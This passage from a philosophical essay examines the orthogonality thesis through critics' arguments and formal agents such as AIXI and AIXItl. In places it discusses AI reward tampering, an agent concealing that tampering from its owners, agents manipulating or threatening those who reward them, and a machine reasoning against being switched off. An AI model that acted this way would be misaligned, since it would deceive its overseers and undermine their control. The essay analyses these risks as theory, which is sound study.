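Other critics also do not claim that the connection is necessary. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that intelligence is causally correlated with having true moral beliefs, that such beliefs constrain final goals, and that superintelligent agents are therefore "very likely" to be moral. It targets Armstrong's claim that intelligence puts extremely little constraint on goals. A strong correlation might well count against that claim, but it would not show that exceptions are impossible. Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, suggests that responsiveness to evidence and to ethically relevant features may develop together, so that removing responsiveness to ethical features would seriously damage a machine's general intelligence. Railton finds some support in the cognitive deficits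 of psychopaths, but he does not claim that every way of building a superintelligence would make it moral.

*The domain of orthogonality*, a forum essay, gives a more specific reason to think that a dangerous machine could not stay ignorant of morality. People would resist being turned into paperclips, so the machine would have to predict their actions well, which would require understanding the morals that guide them. If moral truths motivate everyone who understands them, gaining this understanding would change the machine's goal.

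One difficulty is that knowing what people *believe* to be right is different from knowing what is right. An atheist can learn exactly when the monks in a monastery will pray, and why, without coming to believe in God. The essay allows that implicit knowledge of moral truths might not motivate action, and that a sufficiently powerful machine might not need to predict people at all. On the metaphysical reading, a simpler problem is that a possible world containing a paperclip maximizer need not contain any people.

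### Irrational but not unintelligent

Another argument against the thesis is that some goals are irrational in themselves, so no fully rational agent would have them. The usual example is a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, a condition Parfit called Future-Tuesday-Indifference. Parfit ruled out any ordinary mistake. The man chooses an operation on Tuesday even though he knows that it will hurt more than one on Wednesday, that he is the one it will hurt, and that "Tuesday" is just a name in a conventional calendar.

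As a commenter called yefreitor pointed out to Bentham's Bulldog, Parfit uses the man to attack the theory that acting rationally just means acting on some consistent set of beliefs and preferences. If the theory were true, the man would be rational, but he plainly isn't. This argument works only if the man's beliefs and preferences are consistent, so it gives no reason to think that an intelligent agent could not be like him. To reach that conclusion, a critic has to assume that intelligence includes the further kind of rationality that the man lacks, which yefreitor calls circular.

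It is less clear that the man could plan well. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, whose character Hortense has the same indifference. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anesthetic, but she knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel. She therefore considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Since her Tuesday self will remember every detail of the plan, she also has to outwit herself. Petersen concludes that Hortense's problem is partly instrumental. Bostrom holds that agents generally have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals from changing, and Hortense's seem to change when each Tuesday begins and again when it ends.

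Even so, the trouble comes from the details of her case. Street also describes a creature that becomes as calm about pain as the Buddha every seventh day, and it can ignore future Tuesdays without inner conflict. A paperclip maximizer has no such trouble either. It wants paperclips on Tuesdays as much as on any other day, so its future self will carry out its plans. It is more like Petersen's example, taken from Allan Gibbard, of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering. Caligula's goal may be irrational, but it doesn't interfere with his plans.

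### Does moral understanding have to motivate?

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines motivational internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgment is necessarily linked, either conceptually or metaphysically, to at least some motivation to act on it. Which kind of link it is matters greatly to the third premise.

Dung takes the link to be conceptual. He considers *amoralists*, people who understand moral theory very well but have no motivation to do what it recommends. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives other people excellent ethical advice. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist and deny only that the professor's moral judgments are genuine. On one account, which goes back to R. M. Hare, the professor uses "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean roughly what other people call wrong.

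Dung then imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong but turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this scenario and implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgment. Dung calls this result "not comforting."

His reply shows that "grasp" is ambiguous. An agent might grasp a moral truth in the thin sense that it can state the truth, explain it and apply it correctly to new cases. A superintelligence would plausibly grasp moral truths in this sense, but so does the amoralist, who is not motivated by them. In a thicker sense, grasping a moral truth might include being motivated by it. The third premise is then true by definition, but the second premise assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, that every sufficiently intelligent agent must be morally motivated.

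A realist can try to avoid this problem by claiming that the link is metaphysical. On this view, moral truths by their nature motivate anyone who understands them, even in the thin sense, regardless of what that person wanted before. Dung's reply does not address this version, because he treats internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. If the link is metaphysical and every superintelligence would understand the moral truths, the paperclip maximizer is impossible. But the realist then has to explain the amoralist professor, presumably by saying that the professor still fails to understand something. The harder it is to say what the professor is missing, the less obvious it is that a good planner would need it.

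Mooney, who is not a realist, suggests a connection that doesn't depend on moral truths. If people get better at imagining what it is like to live in slavery, they become less likely to support it, so a better understanding of ordinary facts changes what they value. But he says this depends on how an agent is constructed. Such knowledge affects people's values because of how humans are built, which doesn't show that it would affect the values of every possible agent.

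### Bostrom's replies if Hume is wrong

In replying to anti-Humeans, Bostrom grants for the sake of argument that some beliefs can motivate without desire. He says the orthogonality thesis would still hold if an agent's standing desires could be strong enough to override such beliefs, if high intelligence did not require such beliefs, or if someone could build a mind with nothing like beliefs and desires and give it any goal. He doesn't argue at length that any of these is possible, so how much his replies establish depends on what else supports them.

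The possibility of desires that override moral beliefs has the best support, because people have such desires. Häggström mentions a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for the next shot. Such a man may know that this is wrong. Whatever actually happens is possible, so moral beliefs do not have to determine what someone does, at least in human minds. It takes a further step to say the same of a superintelligence, but more skill at planning would seem to help the addict steal without weakening his desire for heroin.

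Bentham's Bulldog disagrees because people do overcome strong instincts by reflecting on them. A machine with a powerful urge to make paperclips might likewise experience pleasure and realize that pleasure was more worth bringing about. That could happen, but the necessity claim requires that it happen to every sufficiently intelligent agent, and people only sometimes overcome their instincts this way. This reply of Bostrom's cannot, however, show that an agent could want *nothing but* paperclips, since by assumption the agent's moral beliefs give it some other motive, however weak.

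If the second reply is right, that agent is possible too, but this reply has less support. Bostrom's definition of intelligence does not include moral understanding, so an agent that plans impeccably without it is not obviously contradictory. But a description can be free of obvious contradiction and still be impossible to satisfy. For example, Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Human examples don't help much either, because if Railton is right, people who lack moral understanding tend to have other deficits too. So nobody has shown that this agent is possible or given a good reason to think it impossible.

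The alien mind without beliefs or desires is only hypothetical. To show that such a mind is possible, someone would have to explain how it would work and how its designer could give it any goal.

These gaps do not refute the thesis, because a denier still has to prove that the relevant suppositions are false.

### Hume, Kant and goals that a machine has to learn

In 2010, Chalmers also contrasted two views of machine values. On the view he associates with Hume, a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. On the view he associates with Immanuel Kant, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational system would be fully moral. If Kant is right and intelligence goes along with rationality, an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, should also produce a morality explosion. People would then find it harder to control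 the values of later systems, which might reject the values of earlier ones as irrational.

Chalmers leans toward Hume but says he can't be certain. He sees gaps in the Kantian argument. Intelligence and rationality might be separable, or Kant's notion of rationality might already include morality, in which case an intelligent system need not be rational in that sense. On the Humean side, he thinks designs that separate goals from reasoning are certainly possible, at least in limited systems, but it isn't obvious to him that every AI will have such a design or that the design will be effective.

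The 2015 Oxford University Press blog post *What might superintelligences value?* points out that Kantian convergence would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A "myopic machine" might achieve its objectives very efficiently without being such an agent. The post also warns that the values on which rational agents converge might not favor human beings. Häggström makes a similar point using a passage from Bostrom's book. If the true morality requires only maximizing pleasure, a perfectly moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Proving that a superintelligence must be moral would therefore not show that it is safe.

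Petersen gives a different argument that a superintelligence might become moral, and he tries to use only assumptions that Bostrom accepts. He begins with how hard it is to define a paperclip. Do staples count? Does a paperclip count if it is only 20 nanometers long, or if it could never clip paper because all the paper has been turned into paperclips? Nobody could program in all the answers beforehand, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is.

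It's hard to see how anyone could *learn* a final goal. If a machine revises its goal to meet some deeper standard, that standard was already its real final goal. If it revises the goal without any standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He proposes that the machine can aim at overall coherence among its beliefs and possible goals. He thinks this standard has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself.

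Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or ultimately between oneself and others. A shared goal connects the different versions, and also connects them back to the humans who designed the machine. A machine that understood this would try to make paperclips that its designers could use. Since there is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either, the machine would end up looking for a coherent way to fit everyone's goals together. Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

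The step back to the designers is the least convincing. A woman may know that her parents raised her to take over the family bakery and still not have that as her goal. Blurring the line between agents also doesn't determine how much weight a machine should give to each one's goals. Petersen gives only about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical". He also allows for an exception, where someone specifies a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so exactly that there is nothing left to learn. If a superintelligence could arise with such a simple goal, he says, we would still be in serious trouble. So his argument, like Bentham's Bulldog's, is mainly about what is likely.

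*Value convergence through rational inquiry* also starts from vague goals, and proposes making machines rational enough to investigate what our value terms refer to. This could matter a great deal for a machine whose goal is to do what is "good", but one whose goal is to make wire bent to an exact specification would have no reason to care what "good" refers to. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* makes the more limited claim that value judgments emerge in the process of pursuing a *final* goal, and largely accepts that the final goal itself can be arbitrary. That is compatible with orthogonality, which does not imply that instrumental goals are independent of intelligence.

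### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object less to the thesis itself than to what people use it for. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human existence as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
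3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes meaning between them, which would make the argument invalid. In the first premise, it means *general* intelligence, the kind humans have, but much more of it. In the second, it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals.

Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. Humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them for ethical reasons, so a machine that far exceeds humans in almost every domain should be able to do so too. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a poor way to spend a life. Müller and Cannon say that without substantial new arguments, it isn't credible that general intelligence can be combined with any goal.

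Now suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Computers already play Go far better than any human, but a Go program isn't dangerous, because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realize, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They say the line between the two kinds of thought "seems to be arbitrary".

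Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could consider whether some things matter more than winning, but being able to consider a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "more important" means more important by the standard of the machine's own goal, then nothing is more important than winning, and a clever machine will see that. If it means objectively more important, the machine might accept that some things are more important than winning and still not care.

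The line might not be arbitrary, because the thought about being turned off changes how many games the machine can expect to win, while the thought that other things are more important than Go does not. A machine that is good at planning to win will therefore have the first thought and act on it.

Reflecting on its goals would not necessarily lead the machine to change them either. As in Yudkowsky's Gandhi example, a paperclip maximizer would judge a change of goal by its current goal, and would usually refuse. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer. The captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and will destroy every paperclip it can find if the machine refuses. The machine agrees because changing its goal will result in more paperclips.

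The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't rise above this narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that if it switched, its final goal would never really have been paperclips. He later admits that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of that kind, which would be false if the Tall Order were true. His reply works against the charge that the line is arbitrary, but it cannot refute someone who believes that moral knowledge motivates every agent that has it.

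Müller and Cannon have a "significant concern" that superintelligent planning would require an understanding of agents and of ethical reflection, but they grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible. This concession may be the most important part of their paper for the metaphysical reading, because anyone who wants to show that a paperclip maximizer could not exist in any possible world has to defend a stronger claim than theirs.

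### Defining intelligence to include good ends

Some critics might prefer to say that an agent that wants only paperclips is simply not intelligent, whatever else it can do. Let Px mean that x has superhuman skill at prediction and planning, Wx that x has good final goals, and Cx that x wants only paperclips. We could define general intelligence, Gx, as having both the skill and the good goals:

Gx = Px ∧ Wx

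Assuming that wanting only paperclips isn't good, no x can have both Wx and Cx. It follows that

¬◇∃x(Gx ∧ Cx)

The orthogonality thesis is now false by definition for every goal that isn't good. But the definition has no bearing on whether

◇∃x(Px ∧ Cx)

is true. If a machine with that skill and that goal was possible before we changed the definition, it is still possible. It just doesn't count as generally intelligent any more. To rule it out, a critic has to show that the skill itself always brings good goals, or in symbols

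□∀x(Px → Wx)

No definition of "intelligence" can establish this, because the word doesn't appear in it.

Dung makes the same kind of point about amoralists. If someone decides that only motivated agents make genuine moral judgments, the amoralist professor no longer counts as making any, but the professor's abilities and motives stay the same.

Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to escape human control would also have to be able to reflect on its goals, a claim that goes beyond redefining a word. But a machine that can reflect on its goals may not end up with good ones. Müller and Cannon also conclude that highly capable instrumental AI, which lacks this ability, could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, although they would not call it a general superintelligence.

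## What idealized agents such as AIXI prove

We can better test whether skill at planning always brings good goals by specifying an agent mathematically than by imagining one. The specification fixes what the agent does in every situation it could meet, so any conflict between the agent's skill and its goal would have to appear in the mathematics. If the specification accepts any goal as an input, it covers a range of goals at once.

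The best-known specification of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with the standard theory for choosing a series of actions under uncertainty.

### How AIXI works

In each cycle k, AIXI chooses an action aₖ, and its environment returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. AIXI's lifetime ends after cycle m. AIXI starts with only one assumption about its environment, which is that some computer program generates it.

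AIXI begins by giving every such program a weight. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program gets 1/1024, and each extra bit halves the weight. This is a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. AIXI then learns by discarding any program whose output contradicts what it has observed.

Next, AIXI calculates the expected reward of each action, using the weights of the remaining programs. Suppose that this is the last cycle, that AIXI can press a left or a right button, and that two programs remain. The 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for pressing left and nothing for pressing right. The 12-bit program gives 3 for right and nothing for left. Pressing left scores 1 × 1/1024, or 4/4096, and pressing right scores 3 × 1/4096, so AIXI presses left. If the 12-bit program gave 5 for right, AIXI would press right.

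When more cycles remain, AIXI looks ahead as a chess program does. It considers each action, everything the environment might send back, the best action after that, and so on to the end of its life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole procedure in one line. In the version below, the parentheses after each "max" and Σ show what varies:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

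U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that produce exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when U runs them on the actions a₁ to aₘ. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. Each other Σ sums over what the environment might send. Each "max" gives the value of the best action at that point, and "arg max" gives the action that achieves the maximum.

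### Changing the goal

The formula doesn't specify what the rewards are for. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong points out that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal. If a device rewards AIXI for each new paperclip, AIXI will look for ways to get more paperclips made, and if it rewards AIXI for each cured patient, AIXI will look for cures. The weights, the discarding of programs and the look-ahead are the same in both cases. Leike and Hutter (2015) give an extreme example in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns the best possible reward maximizer into the best possible reward minimizer.

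Hutter describes MC-AIXI-CTW, a small working approximation of AIXI that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The same program learned each game, and only the source of its observations and rewards changed.

AIXI bears on the argument whose premises are that every superintelligent agent grasps the moral truths and that every agent that grasps them is motivated by them. AIXI's beliefs are weighted programs that predict observations and rewards. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, whichever programs fit its observations. If having the right programs counts as grasping the moral truths, then an agent can grasp them without being motivated by them, and the second premise is false. If it doesn't count, then an agent can predict and plan as well as AIXI does without grasping them, and the first premise is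 false. Both conclusions assume that AIXI is possible and deserves to be called superintelligent. Yudkowsky likewise says that claims about what all possible minds must do are "clearly false for these particular agents".

Armstrong adds another theoretical agent, based on Laplace's demon. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows the position of every particle and all the forces of nature, and so can calculate the entire future. Armstrong's version is a supercomputer outside the universe, with as much computing power as it needs and a decent understanding of physics. It advises an obedient agent inside the universe that has some measurable goal. Its advice would change the future it is calculating, so it can calculate what would follow from each piece of advice it might give. Those calculations don't depend on whether the agent wants to make paperclips or cure diseases.

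A critic could object that the skill belongs to the demon and the goal to the client, so no single agent has both. Armstrong counts committees and corporations as agents if they act like agents, and by that standard the demon and client together are one agent. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis "seems true" in the extreme theoretical case, though he grants that no such agent is practical.

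### Coherent, and perhaps metaphysically possible

Hutter says that AIXI is free of internal contradictions by construction. If its lifetime is finite, the construction works for any scoring rule whose scores have an upper and a lower limit, not just for a sum of rewards. Suppose there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards. Then there are finitely many policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do after each possible history. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1, because no valid program is the opening part of another. Since the scores are also bounded, every policy has a definite expected score, and at least one policy has the highest.

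An agent that lives forever may have no best policy for some goals. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an agent that receives a single payment of 1 − 1/t, where t is the time it first presses a button. The agent should press eventually, but waiting one more step always increases the payment, so there is no best policy. They avoid this problem by requiring utility functions to be *continuous*, which roughly means that a long enough stretch of history determines the total utility as closely as one likes. Some goals fail this condition, but a defender of the orthogonality thesis can replace "as many paperclips as possible, forever" with a version that discounts the distant future.

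AIXI therefore strongly supports the coherence reading. No one has found a contradiction in its mathematics, which is far more explicit than a mental picture. This leaves open whether AIXI's formula describes intelligence and a final goal.

The metaphysical reading requires a possible world in which something behaves according to the formula. AIXI's incomputability is an obstacle to this. To apply the formula exactly, a machine would have to determine which programs ever produce a given output, and Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable rules this out for ordinary computers. Hutter describes AIXI as only limit-computable, meaning that a computer could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody could tell when it had settled.

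A machine could get around this by finishing infinitely many steps. It might spend half a minute on the first step, a quarter of a minute on the next, and so on, finishing them all within a minute. If a world with such a machine is possible, so is a world with AIXI. A necessitarian must say that no such world is possible, since our laws do not seem to allow it. Others may be wary because the grim reaper paradox shows that a story with infinitely many stages can contain a hidden contradiction.

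Leike and Hutter prove that for any margin of error, however small, some computable policy scores within that margin of AIXI. Such a policy stores AIXI's actions for the first k cycles in a table and acts arbitrarily afterwards. If the agent discounts later rewards and k is large enough, those later actions barely affect its score. The table has an entry for every history that could occur in the first k cycles, so the policy can respond to surprises, unlike a fixed list of moves. No general method exists for working out the entries, but the table is finite. A possible world therefore needs only enough memory to hold the table, not a machine that completes infinitely many steps.

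Even a short life would need a huge table. If the agent receives one bit of information per cycle and lives for 300 cycles, the table has 2³⁰⁰ − 1 entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could store roughly that many bits. There is also a philosophical objection, based on Ned Block's 1981 argument that intelligent behavior is not enough for intelligence. His example was a machine that looks up all its replies. If he was right, the table acts as a superb planner would but does no planning, so a defender who wants an agent that computes its plans needs a different example.

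### AIXItl and its cost

Hutter's own answer to incomputability is AIXItl, which limits the length of the programs it considers to l bits and their running time to t steps per cycle. These programs are possible policies for the agent, not possible environments as in AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets out the algorithm:

1. Write down every string of bits of a chosen length l_P and check whether it encodes a proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs for which there is such a proof.
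2. Throw out those longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. Each proposes an action and claims a future reward for it. A program that takes longer than t steps gets a claim of zero.
4. Take the action with the highest claim, receive the next observation and reward, and repeat.

The proofs are essential because without them AIXItl would always select the program with the highest claimed reward, however inflated the claim. Hutter shows that AIXItl's claimed rewards are at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The guarantee does not cover programs that might choose very good actions but need an unreasonably long time to justify their claims.

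The time per cycle is of the order of t × 2ˡ, since there are 2ˡ programs of l bits and each may run for t steps. If l is 400, there are

2⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2.58 × 10¹²⁰

programs to run. Lloyd estimates that the observable universe can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. Even if each program ran for a single step, one cycle of AIXItl could therefore use up the capacity of the whole universe.

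The logarithm of 2 to base 10 is about 0.30103, so 2⁴⁰⁰ is about 10 to the power 120.41. Lloyd's figure comes from a theorem of quantum mechanics that a system's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second. He multiplies the limit for all the matter within the cosmic horizon by the age of the universe. His formula is ρc⁵T⁴/ħ, where ρ is the density of matter, c is the speed of light, T is the age of the universe and ħ is Planck's reduced constant. It gives about 2 × 10¹¹⁹ for a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic meter and an age of ten billion years. A simplified formula in the same paper, the square of the ratio of the universe's age to the Planck time, gives about 3 × 10¹²¹. So 10¹²⁰ is a rough figure, as Lloyd makes clear. The imprecision hardly matters here, because a universe with a hundred times the capacity could handle programs fewer than seven bits longer.

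Four hundred bits is only fifty characters of text, and nobody would expect a program that short to outwit humanity. A one-megabyte program has eight million bits, and the number of such programs has about 2.4 million digits. The preparation in step 1 takes even longer, on the order of l_P² × 2 to the power l_P, and Hutter notes that l_P is typically much larger than l. With proofs of 800 bits, AIXItl would have to check about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ strings before its first action.

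An AIXItl that might count as superintelligent therefore cannot exist in the observable universe as Lloyd describes it. It could exist in a world with ordinary, finite computers and vastly more matter and time, so it supports the metaphysical reading without requiring a machine that finishes infinitely many steps. It neither establishes the nomological reading nor counts as evidence against it. AIXItl needs so much computation because it searches blindly through every program, and a better method might find good plans with far less. Neither formula for the computation required contains a term for what the rewards measure, so blind search takes as much computation for curing patients as for making paperclips.

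*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound on a universal measure of intelligence and describes approximations to it as impractical. Armstrong makes a separate argument about agents that could exist in our world, and Christiano's worries about efficiency apply to those agents, not to AIXI.

### Wanting reward is not wanting paperclips

An AIXI that receives a reward for each paperclip maximizes reward, and makes paperclips only as a means to it. Suppose a device counts the paperclips and sends a reward pulse down a wire for each one. Among the programs that fit AIXI's observations so far, one predicts a reward for each new paperclip, and another, slightly longer, predicts a reward for each pulse in the wire. Their predictions match as long as nobody tampers with the wire. If AIXI finds that it can produce the pulses itself, it no longer needs to make paperclips, except perhaps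 to hide the change from its owners.

A forum post, *Universal agents and utility functions*, compares AIXI to an agent that wants the bars on a screen to be as high as possible but cannot connect the bars to anything in its environment. In his 2003 paper, Hutter already expected that very intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. He thought AIXI would probably not tamper with its own reward signal, because this would be bad for its long-term survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs. Even if he is right, AIXI would refrain for the sake of later rewards. For reasons like these, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) sets reward learners aside and assumes a superintelligent machine that values states of the world.

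AIXI alone thus supports only one point on Bostrom's graph, an agent of the highest intelligence that wants only reward. This is consistent with a different inevitability thesis, that every highly intelligent agent ends up caring only about its own inputs.

The obvious repair is to replace the sum of rewards with another utility function. Wyeth and Hutter allow any continuous utility function of the agent's history, meaning everything it does and observes. The goal is then part of the agent's definition instead of arriving through a reward signal. But the history still includes only what the agent can observe of the world. If its utility function counts the paperclips that appear on camera, a good picture of paperclips held in front of the lens will score as well as real paperclips. Alex Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) raises this objection and proposes a version meant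 to avoid it.

To give an agent a goal about the world itself, the score can depend on the program q that generates the world. A program determines what happens behind the agent's back as well as what reaches its sensors. The end of the formula becomes

Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) · u(q, a₁…aₘ)

where the sum again covers the programs that fit the history, and u is the number of paperclips in the world that q generates when the agent acts as a₁ to aₘ, up to some maximum. Two programs may produce identical camera images, one with a warehouse full of paperclips behind the wall and one with an empty warehouse. The agent now prefers the full one, even if it will never look inside. The earlier argument for a best policy also still works, because it assumed only that scores have limits.

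Such a function would be very hard to write down, because u has to identify the paperclips in every program's description of its world, and those descriptions might use atoms, fields or a physics nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky agrees that AIXItl's goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, and that it would not be easy to give it goals about diamonds in its environment, but he thinks one suitable design of any kind is enough for the orthogonality thesis.

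On the coherence and metaphysical readings, a defender can also avoid the problem by choosing a u that counts paperclips in programs that track atoms in one particular format and assigns zero to all other programs. The agent then acts as if only worlds described in that format mattered. This would be a serious handicap in most worlds, but in a world that does run on such a program, the agent wants real paperclips and plans well to get them. The metaphysical reading requires only one such world for this goal.

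### Some AIXIs are stupid

Hutter's argument that AIXI is the most intelligent agent depends on the weights, which depend on the choice of universal machine U. A program that takes 10 bits on one universal machine might take 10,000 on another. This makes little difference for pure prediction, because the predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, and a bad choice of U adds only a limited number of mistakes. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct a bad start.

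Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of U can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, as long as it expects enough reward from doing so. They choose U so that a very short program describes a world that is normal while the agent presses left. If the agent ever presses anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. An AIXI that uses this U puts most of its weight on that world, so it keeps pressing left and never makes the observation that would refute the threat. The threshold for enough reward is adjustable. If it is set at 1 percent, AIXI obeys for as long as it expects obedience to bring more than 1 percent of the maximum reward.

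One of their corollaries is titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid". Whichever reference machine is used to score intelligence, an AIXI with some other reference machine scores almost as badly as an agent can. Conversely, scoring with a suitably chosen machine makes even "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy. They also show that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Hutter had counted this property in AIXI's favor. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of reference machine.

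So the formula alone does not make an agent intelligent in Bostrom's sense, which requires actual skill. A defender has to add that U is a sensible machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "sensible". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some deliberate exploration helps, but Leike and Hutter warn that an agent exploring enough to escape its bias will knowingly do very damaging or dangerous things.

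None of this makes paperclips a harder goal than kindness. Whatever an agent is rewarded for, a false belief in hell paralyzes it, and a reference machine that gives short programs to the worlds the agent actually meets helps it. The orthogonality thesis requires only some AIXIs to be highly intelligent.

### An agent outside its environment

AIXI affects its environment only through its actions, and nothing in the environment can change how it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, so its owners can unplug it and its processor heats the room.

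AIXI cannot consider the hypothesis that it is part of its environment. All its hypotheses are programs, and no program can generate a world that contains an exact AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable. Muehlhauser and Helm suspect that a reward learner that doesn't model itself could not protect or improve its hardware, and so might never become superintelligent.

AIXI's assumption that the agent is outside its environment is less of a problem for the metaphysical reading than it seems, because such an agent can still be part of a possible world. That world could have two parts, one containing the agent and the other everything it acts on, joined only by a channel for actions and observations. If nothing in the second part could damage the first, AIXI's assumption would be true there, although it is false of any machine in our universe.

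Several researchers have tried to model AIXI as part of its environment. The simplest idea is to let it predict its own actions with the same programs that predict its observations. Wyeth and Hutter show that even when the environment just repeats the agent's last action, the agent might never learn to predict its observations reliably if an adversary picks the actions. They don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause this failure.

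They prefer a 2015 approach that uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. It answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. With such an oracle, an AIXI-like agent's hypotheses can include the agent itself. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a computer could approximate the agent better and better over time. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and how it would treat its own self-improvement is an open question.

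### Agents that can rewrite themselves

AIXI's goal never changes because nothing can change its formula, so AIXI is a poor guide to agents that can edit their own code. Yudkowsky admits that if simple formulas like AIXI were our only evidence for the thesis, self-reflection might still undo orthogonality by leading every agent that can examine itself to the same goal.

In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues studied when idealized agents that can modify themselves would choose to keep their goals. An agent that judges possible futures by its *present* utility function has no reason to replace that function, much as Gandhi has no reason to take the pill. But an agent that judges each future by the utility function it would have *then* has a reason to adopt one that gives everything the highest score. Whether an agent keeps its goal therefore depends on how it evaluates such changes, and this result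 holds for any goal.

Other research, on *tiling agents*, concerns how an agent could trust a successor that is too complex for it to simulate. Suppose the agent will build a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a formal system that can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" can already prove P. A consistent agent therefore cannot prove in general that its own methods of proof are reliable. It can approve only successors that use weaker methods, and after many generations those methods might be very weak.

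Researchers found partial ways around the problem of self-reflection. According to Yudkowsky, the best designs as of early 2017 were fully reflective, kept their goals stable and could handle uncertainty about mathematics. Their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If it were exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a statement of size n, then n = 9 would require about 10¹⁵⁴ steps, far beyond Lloyd's limit. Yudkowsky stresses that all these designs leave the choice of utility function free and that nothing about them suggests orthogonality is false. They therefore remove the worry about self-reflection on the coherence reading, and on the metaphysical reading if there are worlds with enough computing power.

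More recent work has not produced an efficient version. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still describes the results on goal preservation as conditional results about idealized agents, and leaves open whether today's language-model systems would preserve their goals and constraints through a long series of updates. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses the separate danger that an agent may lose some of its ability to learn later by editing itself to perform better now. Such an agent could keep its goal but become less able to pursue it.

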